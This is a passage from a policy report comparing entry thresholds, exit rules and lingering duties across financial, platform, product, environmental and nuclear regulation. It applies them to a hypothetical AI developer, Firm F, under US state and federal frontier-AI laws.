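The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry other people's content. Platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have extra duties, including assessing the risks they create for society. At least every six months, services must publish their average monthly user numbers for the previous six months. The extra duties apply only after the European Commission designates a service, which then has four months to comply.

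The European Commission revokes a designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. The extra duties end four months after the Commission notifies the service, so a platform whose audience collapses keeps them for at least 16 months. A departing platform could stop almost immediately, so it needs this delay less than a new entrant, which gets the same four months to set up its risk assessments.

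On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Roblox, where people create and play games, had 46.6 million users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* notes that this is only 1.6 million above the threshold. A fall of 4 percent would take Roblox below it, but a rise back above it during the following year could restart the count.

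A company can still contest a designation after it has been revoked. The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornography site, in 2023 and revoked the designation in 2025. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the operator still asked an EU court to annul the original decision, arguing that new data showed it should never have had the status. Revocation ends the duties from then on, but annulment could also remove the basis for penalties covering the earlier period.

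### A company that hovers around a line

The table uses the SEC's thresholds for large accelerated filers to show the effect of a separate exit threshold. It follows a hypothetical company that starts outside the tier and whose float then moves around $700 million for six years. It compares three rules: a single threshold of $700 million, the current rule with its exit threshold of $560 million, and a rule under which the company must reach $700 million two years in a row to enter. For simplicity, each year's float decides that year's status.

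| Year | Public float | Single line | Separate exit threshold | Two years to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $720 million | in | in | out |
| 2028 | $680 million | out | in | out |
| 2029 | $710 million | in | in | out |
| 2030 | $650 million | out | in | out |
| 2031 | $705 million | in | in | out |
| 2032 | $540 million | out | out | out |

With a single threshold, the company changes status six times. With a separate exit threshold, it changes twice and is in the tier for five years. The two-year rule also prevents switching, but only because the company never enters the tier.

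Moving in and out of regulation frequently is expensive if the company has to prepare from scratch each time. If an audit of financial controls costs $1 million in the first year and $600,000 in each consecutive year after that, the company pays $3 million under the single line, for three separate first years. Under the separate exit threshold, it pays $3.4 million for five consecutive years, so investors get two more years of audited controls for an extra $400,000.

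The drawback is that similar companies can have different duties. In 2030, this company has the full set of duties with a float of $650 million, while a competitor with the same float does not, because its float peaked at $690 million. The gap between the entry and exit thresholds also has to be wide compared with normal changes in whatever the law measures. If the exit threshold were $690 million, the company would leave in 2028 and keep switching in and out.

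The bank rule uses one dollar figure and releases a firm after a full year below it. Under a rule of that kind, a company whose float settled just under the line, at $690 million, would get out after a year, but under the SEC's rule it would never get out. A waiting period is therefore better at releasing a firm that has shrunk slightly for good, though a separate exit threshold is better at preventing small random movements from changing a firm's status.

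### Windows, exits and tails compared

Most of these size tests use a window of a year or less. Rule 12g-4's three-year asset test is the main exception, and it applies only to very small companies. Section 117 has no moving window, so leaving its scope depends on a vote.

| Rule | Window or measuring date | Exit rule | Tail duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap dealers | dealing in the preceding 12 months | application to withdraw; at least 12 months' registration if still dealing | records for the life of each swap plus five years |
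| Large banks, Category IV | average assets over four quarters | below $100 billion in each of four quarters | none in the category rule |
| Large accelerated filers | public float on one day a year | float below $560 million | ordinary reporting continues |
| Registered shares, Rule 12g-4 | holders of record when the company files | certificate of fewer than 300 holders, or 500 with few assets | registration lasts 90 more days, without regular reports |
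| Past public sales, Section 15(d) | holders at the start of each financial year | suspension below 300 holders | reporting returns if the count does |
| Section 117 | assets on 1 January 2010 and past bailout aid | two-thirds vote of the Council, including its chair | Federal Reserve supervision until release |
| Former brokers, FINRA | none; depends on registration | end of registration | two years of jurisdiction, with a possible restart |
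| Very large online platforms | average monthly users over six months | a full year below 45 million users | extra duties for four months after notice |

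## Duties that outlast production: devices, vehicles, chemicals and nuclear plants

Most of the financial rules depend on a firm's current size. In product and environmental law, duties more often depend on what a firm has left behind, such as pacemakers in patients or spent fuel in storage. A firm may still have these duties after it shrinks or closes its factory.

### Records that run from the last unit

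The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to keep a device's technical documentation for at least 10 years after it places the last device on the market, or 15 years for implants. If a company sells a hip implant model from 2020 to 2030, it must keep the file until 2045. The EU's AI Act counts its 10-year period from the first sale. If the implant rule did the same, its 15 years would end in 2035, when the newest implants were five years old.

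The manufacturer must also collect safety data throughout the device's lifetime, including after sales end. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt or closes early, the country where it is based must ensure that the documentation stays available to the authorities.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, uses a similar period. A company must keep the information it needs for its REACH duties for at least 10 years after it last made, imported, supplied or used a substance. If the company closes or sells the business, the duty passes to the liquidator or to whoever takes over supplying the substance. The American AI texts have no equivalent for a developer's records, so it is unclear who would keep Firm F's files if the firm dissolved.

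Under REACH, a manufacturer that stops making a substance can end its registration. The authorities can then normally demand no further information about the substance, unless it may pose a long-term risk to health or the environment. In that case, their power to demand information can last as long as the risk does. The record-keeping period depends on when the manufacturer last supplied the substance.

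### Vehicle recalls

Under US law, a vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and repair it free of charge. The repair need not be free if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 calendar years before the recall notice. For tires, the limit is five years. Congress raised the vehicle limit from ten years to 15 in 2015.

The 15-year limit on free repairs runs separately for each vehicle, starting from its first sale. If a manufacturer announces a recall in 2030, it must repair a car first sold in 2018 for free. It can charge to repair an identical car first sold in 2012, but it must still warn both owners. The statute sets no deadline for bringing in a vehicle that qualified when the notice went out, so a manufacturer may have to make free repairs on cars much older than 15 years.

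Since 2012, the statute has provided that manufacturers reorganizing under Chapter 11 bankruptcy must still carry out recalls, and it treats the cost as a priority claim of the US government. That priority is worth little if the company has no money, and the provision does not mention liquidation under Chapter 7.

Owners are better protected when another solvent company shares the duty. The airbag maker Takata went bankrupt in 2017 while tens of millions of its defective inflators were still on the road. Repairs continued because US law treats a defect in a vehicle's original equipment as a defect in the vehicle, which made the carmakers responsible too. The American AI laws do not make a company that builds a product on Firm F's model responsible for the model in this way.

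### Product liability and software updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

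The right to compensation also expires 10 years after the product that caused the harm went on the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years if the person could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear. For example, someone who developed cancer 18 years after faulty software delivered too much radiation could still claim. The longer limit does not cover property damage, such as a house fire after 11 years.

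A software update restarts the 10-year limit only if it substantially modifies the product. If product safety rules do not define substantial modification, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. If a company sells an internet-connected boiler on 1 March 2027, a routine security patch in 2033 leaves the limit at 1 March 2037. An upgrade in 2033 that makes the boiler run in a new and riskier way could move the limit to 2043.

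A manufacturer's control over updates also affects what it is liable for within those 10 years. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defense if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. If hackers used an unpatched flaw to start a fire in 2035, the boiler's maker could be liable even if the boiler met every expectation in 2027. But control alone does not extend the 10-year limit, so if the same fire happened in 2038, the owner would normally have no claim under the directive.

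This gives manufacturers some reason to give up control of old products, since the directive does not itself require them to supply updates. A developer has full control of a model that runs only on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, it cannot make anyone install a safer version, but it could still release one, and a court might treat that ability as enough control.

Firm F first sells its model in the EU on 1 January 2027, so the ordinary limit on liability would fall on 1 January 2037, eight and a half years after the service closes. During that time, the firm would be liable only if someone suffered damage and could trace it to a defect. Under the directive, no regulator would inspect the firm or ask it for reports.

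### Nuclear plants

Under long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, the license of a permanently closed US nuclear plant continues, even past its expiry date, until the Commission notifies the owner in writing that the license has ended. Until then, the owner must keep the plant and its spent fuel safe and work toward decommissioning, which means removing the plant and its radioactive contamination.

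A nuclear plant owner's duties change in stages. The owner certifies that it has permanently stopped operating the plant, and then that it has removed the fuel from the reactor. After both certifications, it may not run the reactor again, and many requirements for operating plants no longer apply. It normally has 60 years from the shutdown to finish decommissioning. To end the license, it must submit a plan and carry out a final radiation survey showing that the site is safe to release.

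A nuclear plant's owner can have duties long after the plant is dismantled. Maine Yankee stopped producing power in the 1990s, and its owner finished dismantling it in 2005. The owner still holds a license and guards the spent fuel on the site because the federal government has never collected it.

Nuclear plant owners must also set money aside for decommissioning while the plant is earning revenue. AI developers have no comparable duty. An AI law could require them to set aside enough money to guard the weights or delete them securely, which would cost far less than dismantling a reactor. The final survey, in which an inspector measures radiation at the site, would be harder to adapt to AI because nobody can prove that no copy of a model exists somewhere else.

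### The origins of "once in, always in"

American regulators have argued for three decades about whether a plant should keep strict duties after it cuts its hazardous air emissions. The Clean Air Act treats a plant as a "major source" if it emits, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. Plants below both thresholds are "area sources". An enforceable cap in a plant's permit can lower the amount it is counted as able to emit.

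Major sources must meet standards based on the best-controlled plants in their industry. Area sources usually have weaker standards, or none. Complying with the major-source standards can bring a plant's emissions below the threshold that triggered them. Suppose a furniture factory emits 40 tons of solvents a year, with no single solvent above 9 tons, and new controls reduce the total to 12 tons. If its status depends only on current emissions, the factory can become an area source, run the controls less often and let its emissions rise to just under 25 tons.

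In May 1995, John Seitz, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), addressed this problem in a memo. A plant could leave the major category until the date it first had to meet a substantive requirement of a standard. After that, it had to follow that standard permanently, even if its emissions fell. This became known as the "once in, always in" policy.

The policy was narrower than its nickname suggested. According to EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2020), if complying with one standard brought a plant below the thresholds, the agency did not treat it as a major source for later standards. The furniture factory would have had to keep its solvent controls but could have avoided a new standard for its boilers. The memo was also meant to last only until EPA amended its regulations. EPA proposed a replacement in 2007 but never finalized it, so the policy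 lasted more than 22 years.

*Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a tracker kept by Harvard Law School's environmental program (EELP), gives the main argument for the policy, which is that without it a plant could switch to weaker controls and pollute more, harming people who live nearby. The main argument against it is that a company had less reason to find a cleaner process if doing so would never free it from the strict standard. Both arguments are plausible.

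### The 2018 withdrawal and the 2020 rule

William Wehrum, then head of EPA's air office, withdrew the policy in January 2018, and the agency wrote the change into its regulations in 2020. The agency based its case on the text of the Act, whose definitions depend on what a plant emits or could emit and set no date after which the plant's status is fixed. Congress did use dates elsewhere in the same section, to separate new plants from existing ones by when construction began.

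Opponents argued that a plant stays under a standard once it has applied, citing a clause that forbids operating a plant in violation of a standard after the standard's effective date. EPA replied that the clause only requires a plant to follow the standard that applies to it now. On the opponents' reading, it said, a small plant that grew into a major source could have kept the small-plant rules forever. The agency also noted that a standard's effective date can precede its compliance date by up to three years, so the clause did not support the cutoff in the 1995 memo either.

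EPA's reading of the definitions is persuasive because "emits" describes a plant's present condition. The same argument would help an AI developer more under Illinois's wording ("trains") than under California's ("has trained").

The 2020 rule also requires a plant that stops being a major source to notify EPA and to keep the records supporting its new status for as long as it relies on its emission limits. If it becomes a major source again, the strict standards apply immediately. Reclassification does not excuse earlier violations. The American AI laws do not state this last rule explicitly, so it has to be inferred.

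### The effect on emissions

The best evidence on emissions comes from EPA's review of 69 plants that reclassified after January 2018. Permits and other information showed that 68 would keep using the controls or practices that had met the strict standards, or could no longer exceed the thresholds. The remaining plant, which applied coatings, had switched to a formula that could add 4.3 tons of xylene or 18.75 tons of combined pollutants a year.

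Some plants cut emissions so that the rules would no longer cover them. Three plants with boilers or other combustion equipment had been above the thresholds, and they cut their combined emissions by 78.8 tons a year. That is far more than the possible increase at the coating plant, although some of the three might have stopped burning coal anyway.

EPA also modeled what might happen if many more plants reclassified. It found that 128 of 4,068 plants, about 3 percent, could increase their emissions, by a total of 919 to 1,258 tons a year. The agency considered this an overestimate. In a separate scenario, plants near or slightly above the thresholds cut their emissions by 183 tons to qualify. EPA estimated that if all 2,567 plants with emissions comfortably below the thresholds reclassified, they would save $90.6 million a year from reduced monitoring, record-keeping and reporting alone.

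The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposed the withdrawal, projected that emissions from the plants it studied would increase almost two-and-a-half times, to about 450 tons. The permit review suggests that most early leavers did not use the change to increase emissions. But it covered a short period when a later government might have reversed the policy, and EPA read permits instead of measuring emissions before and after. Companies may behave differently once they expect the freedom to last, especially when their controls are expensive to run and easy to turn down.

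### The 2024 rule and its repeal

Under President Biden, EPA tried to stop plants from polluting more after they reclassified, while still allowing them to reclassify. EPA's 2023 proposal, *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources*, would have required a reclassified plant to keep its emissions within the limits of its old standard, using either its existing controls or others that the permitting authority accepted as equally effective. The requirement would have applied retroactively to every plant that had reclassified since January 2018.

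The final rule, EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024), was much narrower. It postponed the general safeguards and dealt only with standards for seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including mercury and PCBs. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to ensure that sources of at least 90 percent of these emissions are subject to strict standards. EPA reasoned that it could not do this if plants were free to leave the standards, so it kept plants under them even if they reclassified after 10 September 2024.

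In 2025, Republicans in Congress introduced a resolution to overturn the rule. One supporter argued in the House debate that the rule "shackles businesses with burdensome red tape" even if they invest heavily in cutting emissions (Congressional Record, 2025). The office of Senator John Curtis, who sponsored the resolution, reports that it passed the Senate by 52 to 46 and the House by 216 to 212. The president signed it on 20 June. The supporters' argument was a fair criticism of the 1995 policy but overstated the reach of the 2024 rule, which still let plants leave standards outside the persistent-pollutant group.

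Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which also bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it, so a future EPA would have difficulty restoring the 2024 protections by regulation. EPA restored the 2020 text in January 2026 and estimated savings of $65.5 million a year (Federal Register, 2026). That seems high, because the 2024 rule had reversed only part of the 2020 rule, and EPA had estimated savings of about $67 million for the whole 2020 rule on a similar basis, though in 2017 dollars.

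In August 2025, the Sierra Club went to court to challenge EPA's earlier finding that the agency had met the 90 percent requirement. The group argued that the repeal had given it new grounds to sue. According to Harvard EELP, as of February 2026 the court had put the case on hold until it decided a challenge to the 2020 rule.

### PFAS: reporting on the past

PFAS are long-lasting chemicals used in products such as firefighting foam and waterproof clothing. A 2023 EPA rule covers anyone who made or imported PFAS, or imported products containing them, in any year from 2011 through 2022. They must report the chemicals' uses, quantities, disposal and hazards. Congress ordered the rule in defense legislation, as Kelley Drye's *EPA Again Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting with New Exemptions and Revised Deadlines* notes.

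Because the starting year is fixed, a company cannot avoid coverage by waiting. A company that imported a single batch of waterproof jackets in 2012 is covered, while one that stopped a large PFAS business in 2010 is not. But a covered company has to submit only one report and keep the supporting records for five years, so its past activity does not create permanent, recurring duties.

In 2021, EPA expected the rule to cost industry about $11 million. After it properly counted importers of finished goods, the estimate rose to more than $870 million, and it was about $843 million in the 2023 rule. A chemical manufacturer probably knows what it made in 2012, but a clothing importer may never have asked its suppliers what was in the fabric, and some of those suppliers may have closed. The rule requires only information that a company knows or can reasonably find out, but even confirming that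 it has nothing to report can take a lot of work.

EPA has postponed the reporting period three times, and it has not yet opened. It was due to open in November 2024, but the software was not ready, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) Reporting and Recordkeeping*. The agency moved the opening to July 2025, then to April 2026. Clifford Chance's *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule* (2026) gives the new date as 31 January 2027, or 60 days after a revised rule takes effect if that is earlier.

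In November 2025, EPA proposed revisions that would exempt imported products, very low concentrations, byproducts and several other categories. The revisions were not final when Clifford Chance wrote in May. Exempting imported products would remove most of the cost, but EPA would also lose information about a major route by which PFAS enter the country. Each delay also makes the records harder to find, since those from 2011 will be about 16 years old by January 2027.

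If a lower computing threshold for AI applied to past training, missing records would be a smaller problem than they are for chemicals. The threshold would affect far fewer companies, and a developer is more likely to have records of its training runs than an importer is to know what chemicals are in a jacket.

### Last unit, remaining hazard or past act

These starting points would give very different results for Firm F:

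| What the duty depends on | Comparison | Result for Firm F |
|---|---|---|
| The last unit sold | EU medical devices, 10 years | duty ends on 30 June 2038, if the service's last day counts as the last sale |
| A remaining hazard | US nuclear licenses | duty ends when a regulator accepts that the weights are gone or no longer dangerous |
| A past act | PFAS reporting | one report on the 2026 training run |

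Counting from the last unit gives a company and its liquidator a definite date, which suits record-keeping. It works less well for security. Firm F could stop guarding the weights in July 2038 even if they were still dangerous, and it would have to guard them until then even if much better models were already free to download.

A duty tied to the hazard avoids both problems, but someone has to measure the hazard. Air regulators can measure emissions in tons, and nuclear regulators can survey a site. To assess an old AI model, a regulator would have to compare its abilities with those of newer models and check how well the company protects the weights. A regulator could do this for a few dozen developers, though it would take more expertise than checking a date.

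A past act is usually the easiest trigger to prove and never changes, so it works well for deciding who owes a single report. It is a weaker basis for duties that continue indefinitely. The 1995 air policy had a particular justification for relying on a past act, because a plant's low emissions might depend on the standard its operator wanted to leave. Firm F's position is different because it leaves California's heavier tier after its revenue falls, while its model weights stay the same.

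## Evasion, unwanted coverage and the choice of window

Under a look-back window, the law stops covering a company once enough time has passed, whatever has happened to its model. If the window is short, a company can fall out of scope while customers still use its model, or arrange its spending and sales so that the law rarely covers it. A long window makes this harder but also keeps covering companies that have left the business and deleted their models.

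### Two firms and three windows

Firm G and Firm H are invented to show the effect of the window alone. Each spends $200 million a month on AI development from January to June 2027, a total of $1.2 billion, and trains one frontier model. Firm G then sells its model and spends nothing more on development until January 2030, when it starts the same six-month program again, repeating this every third year. Firm H leaves the field and deletes every copy of its weights on 31 December 2027.

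Suppose a law covers any company that has spent at least $1 billion within the window, measured on the first day of each month.

| Window | Firm G, which trains every third year | Firm H, which has left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | covered for 9 months in every 36 | covered for 2 months after deleting its weights |
| 24 months | covered for 21 months in every 36 | covered for 14 months after deleting its weights |
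| 36 months | always covered from June 2027 | covered for 26 months after deleting its weights |

Under the 12-month window, Firm G drops out of scope on 1 March 2028 and returns on 1 June 2030. It sells a frontier model for those 27 months with no duties, and by the time it returns it has nearly finished its next program. The 36-month window closes this gap only because it matches the firm's cycle. If Firm G trained every fourth year, it would be out of scope for 15 months in each cycle even under the 36-month window.

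The two firms have identical spending records until January 2030, so no spending test can distinguish them before then. Any window long enough to cover Firm G continuously therefore also covers Firm H. To separate them, the law would have to use another fact, such as whether the company still has its model weights.

Lengthening a window without changing the dollar figure also brings in smaller companies. To reach a $1 billion threshold, a company must spend $1 billion a year with a 12-month window, but only about $333 million a year on average with a 36-month one. A drafter who wanted to change only the duration could raise the 36-month threshold to $3 billion, but then the law would never cover Firm G.

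Short windows are also easier to plan around. A company could spread a $1.2 billion program over 15 months at $80 million a month, so that no 12-month period contained more than $960 million. With a 36-month window, the same company would cross $1 billion after 13 months. Under the states' revenue test, a company expecting $510 million in sales this year could stay below $500 million by starting a $15 million contract in January instead of December. The money then counts toward the next year, so a growing company gains only one year.

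### Ways around the definitions

A company can also try to stay outside the definitions. The routes below are hypothetical, and the readings of the statutes are this report's own, which no court appears to have tested.

**Separate companies.** If a group trains its models in one company and sells access through another, the state laws add the two companies' revenue together. The laws do not define control, however, so it is unclear whether an investor with 30 percent of the votes is an affiliate. Ball's model bill sets the line at 25 percent. The FRONTIER Act's definition is poorly drafted and might not cover two companies that the same parent owns directly.

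The more serious gap is that a company's size includes its affiliates, but a model trained by an affiliate doesn't count as trained by the company. A group could create a new company for each training run, transfer the finished weights to a sister company and dissolve the one that did the training. The sister company would sell a frontier model without having trained one. The EU's definition handles this better, because a provider includes a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name.

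*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that courts can cope with such schemes. It cites veil piercing, which makes owners answer for a company they have abused, and a labor law test that treats closely integrated businesses as one employer. It also argues that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. These arguments are convincing when the corporate structure is a sham, but AI groups can have good commercial reasons to separate research from sales, and a court may find that the statute allows the separation even if it can see what the group has done.

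**Licensing instead of owning.** A company with $5 billion in revenue could pay an unrelated contractor $400 million to train a model and then license it exclusively. The contractor would be the frontier developer but, with no other income, would fall below the states' revenue threshold, and the company could say it had not trained the model.

A court might disagree, since people often say they built a house when they hired a builder. That argument would be stronger if the customer had chosen the data and directed the work than if it had bought rights to a model the contractor was already making. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could also argue that the two companies were a "group of persons acting in concert" and so a single person under the state's act.

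A laboratory might try to keep costs outside the FRONTIER Act's spending definition by exchanging shares for computing. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", so a laboratory that gave a cloud provider shares for $1 billion of computing could argue that it had paid nothing. The better view is that it incurred the cost by giving up the shares, but the bill does not address payment in kind.

Ball's draft would be easier to avoid than the federal bill in one respect. It counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and development, so a company could combine research with product work until research made up 49 percent of a project, then exclude the whole project. The federal bill requires only that an amount be attributable to AI development, so it should count at least the research share.

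**Selling the weights.** A developer could sell its weights to an unrelated hosting company and buy back access, which under the state laws might leave nobody responsible for the model. Illinois briefly considered a rule for the related problem of modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed by Senator Mary Edly-Allen on 19 May, would have excluded the original developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version" of its model. That person would have become a frontier developer if the new version met the definition.

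Read literally, the clause would have released a developer as soon as any outside customer fine-tuned its model. The drafters probably meant only that the original developer should not be responsible for the new version. Another amendment in the Illinois General Assembly removed the clause two days later, and the enacted law does not settle the question.

The Illinois act uses the present-tense verb "trains", but an earlier amendment in the Illinois General Assembly used California's phrase "has trained". The text of 19 May changed the verb and added the clause on modified models. The drafters may have been rewriting the definition to deal with modified versions, without intending to release companies that stop training. If so, Firm F's argument that it has no status in Illinois is somewhat weaker.

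The FRONTIER Act's emergency-order provisions are the hardest to escape through a sale. Under the U.S. House text, an order normally extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. It also binds anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer or its successors violate it. But these rules apply only in emergencies, not to routine duties such as incident reporting.

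### Regulating the firm or the model

Many of these difficulties arise because the laws impose duties on a company based on a model it once trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely less on individual models. Their sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

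Their case against compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. It had learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning. Such models improve when they can use more compute while they reason, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. Anthropic's later disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations strengthens the argument.

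They also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method, or miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine a capable model that contains no information about biological weapons with a weaker one that does. Rules that apply to the whole company can cover all of these risks. Financial regulation often works this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it ships.

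A finished AI model is more like the bank's product than the drug while it remains on its developer's servers, because the developer can still remove its filters or neglect its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning therefore supports duties that continue after training, but their sample trigger would end those duties quickly. Firm F's 2026 spending would keep it covered throughout 2027, but its coverage would end on 1 January 2028, while its model was still on sale. The paper is mainly about which companies to cover while they work at the frontier and does not propose an exit rule.

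The argument for a model trigger is that a model's danger does not depend on who has it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's reason for vetoing California's 2024 bill: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". To address this possibility, an abandoned clause in SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to propose a solution to the legislature after finding that developers well behind the frontier could create substantial catastrophic risk. Adding those developers to the law would still have required a new statute.

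Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this point. They say that if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, regulating large companies will still be necessary but may not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They also accept that a law could combine a computing trigger with company-wide duties, which they call a sensible intermediate step.

Two later articles defend model triggers without mentioning their paper. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado objects that a computing threshold can put models with identical abilities under different rules. She wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. King would keep the computing threshold but also cover any foundation model that scores high enough on one of several tests chosen by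 the Commerce Department.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had already objected that triggers of this kind would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. King's version partly avoids this problem because the government would choose the tests. Officials could run them on any model already on sale, but for an unreleased model they would need the developer's cooperation or a legal duty to test.

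The two proposals would also treat an old model differently. Maldonado wants to limit the category to a relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional rules, so Firm F's model might drop out as newer ones surpassed it. Under King's test, a model's score would not fall with age, so Firm F's model would stay covered unless the department raised the required score. Neither article discusses companies that have stopped training, but King's proposal would need a separate exit rule much more than Maldonado's.

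### What each trigger counts

Evidence from the research group Epoch AI helps show what a computing threshold leaves out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on computing for research with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Research and development spending on computing | Share spent on final training runs |
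|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their share-listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each model, with assumptions about rental prices and how much of a chip's rated speed developers achieve. Those assumptions create wide margins of error, and excluding a single family of video models would reduce the final runs' share at MiniMax to about 12 percent. The finding that final runs are a minority of spending looks much more secure than the differences between the companies.

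The same method gives a more realistic cost of roughly $320 million to $750 million for Firm F's model if its chips achieved 15 to 35 percent of their rated speed and cost $2 an hour, compared with $111 million at full speed. That range is still only 9 to 21 percent of the firm's $3.6 billion in spending.

A computing threshold and a spending test therefore measure quite different parts of the business:

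| Activity | Computing threshold | FRONTIER Act spending test | State revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | counts | counts | does not count |
| Small experiments | probably do not count | count | do not count |
| Guarding stored weights | does not count | counts | does not count |
| Sales of a finished model | do not count | do not count | count |

The FRONTIER Act's list of spending includes "development" and "training" but not "research". If a company could exclude its early experiments as research, most of its computing bill might not count towards the threshold. For a company with OpenAI's 2024 figures, the computing spending that counts would fall from $5 billion to about $500 million, which is below the large tier's threshold before counting staff and other costs. A court should reject this argument, because experiments that help a company design its next model are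 a normal part of developing it. Adding "research" to the list would prevent the argument from being made.

Neither trigger would cover a company like MiniMax at the size Denain and Wu measured. Its total research computing budget was far below $1 billion, and the roughly $32 million it spent on final runs would buy well under 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu also mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on. A company that learns from the leaders like this can skip some of the expensive experiments. Spending tests are therefore weakest against companies close behind the frontier, the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they cannot fill.

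### Five exit designs applied to Firm F

The comparison below is original analysis, although most of the designs have precedents in existing law. It assumes that the separate exit threshold is 80 percent of the entry threshold, as it is for large accelerated filers, and that the statements begin after Firm F closes its service.

| Exit design | When Firm F would leave | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
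| 36-month rolling window | 1 April 2029 | US swap dealers, with a 12-month window |
| Separate exit threshold | 1 January 2029 on state revenue, or 1 June 2029 on federal spending | large accelerated filers |
| Petition to the regulator | when the regulator agrees | section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act |
| Status tied to the model | 30 June 2028 if deployment decides, or when the weights are gone if possession decides | New York's limit on covered models; US nuclear licenses |
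| Seven quarterly statements | 15 April 2030, with only light duties after June 2028 | the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal |

A **rolling window** is the easiest of these to run, because nobody has to apply or judge how dangerous a model is. Financial regulators have long used such windows, but a swap dealer's past contracts measure its business fairly directly. Firm F's spending in 2026 is little evidence of the state of its weights in 2029. The firm would fall out of scope on the same day whether it had deleted the weights or left them on an unprotected server.

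A **separate exit threshold** would keep Firm F classified as large for slightly longer. Under the state revenue test, its revenue would have to fall below $400 million. Its 2027 revenue is exactly $400 million, so it would remain large throughout 2028. This design helps with companies that hover around the line, but it only delays the exit of a company that has permanently stopped.

With a **petition**, the result could depend on the model. Firm F could apply in July 2028 with evidence that it had deleted the weights, or that anyone could already download a better model. The release of Zions under section 117 is a precedent, though an easy case. The FRONTIER Act itself has a small version of this procedure, which lets a developer under an emergency order ask the Secretary of Commerce to lift it and requires an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the risk is no longer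 imminent, but can quickly reject a repeated request that contains nothing new.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set the size and computing thresholds so that they cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others. The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds for everyone, and so cannot apply that standard to Firm F alone. A petition would make this possible. The main danger is delay, because an official who releases a company may be blamed if someone later steals its model, while refusing carries little risk for the official. A deadline, written reasons and a right to reapply when the facts change would help.

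If status depended on deployment, Firm F would no longer be covered from the day it closed its service, even though it still had the weights. A company could also avoid coverage by suspending its service for a week around an audit date, unless the law required a minimum period off the market. The EU's platform rule, which requires a full year below the user threshold, shows how to write such a condition.

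**Tying status to possession** fits the remaining risk more closely, and it would pass the duties to whoever bought the weights. It also gives a company a reason to delete a model it no longer needs, whereas the "once in, always in" air policy weakened that kind of incentive. But the rule would need exceptions for published weights, so that a hospital with a downloaded model doesn't become a regulated developer, and for cloud companies that unknowingly store a customer's weights. Deletion could also destroy evidence about an earlier incident, so the law should require a company to keep a secure copy while an investigation is open. Since nobody can prove deletion, the regulator would have to rely on a signed declaration and penalties for lying.

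**Statements of no activity** would keep Firm F in contact with the regulator for 21 months after the service closed. The precedent is weak because the Commerce proposal never took effect. Even if the statements also covered the weights, they would not require Firm F to fix a lapse in security. The statements would also stop after the seventh, even if the firm still had a dangerous model.
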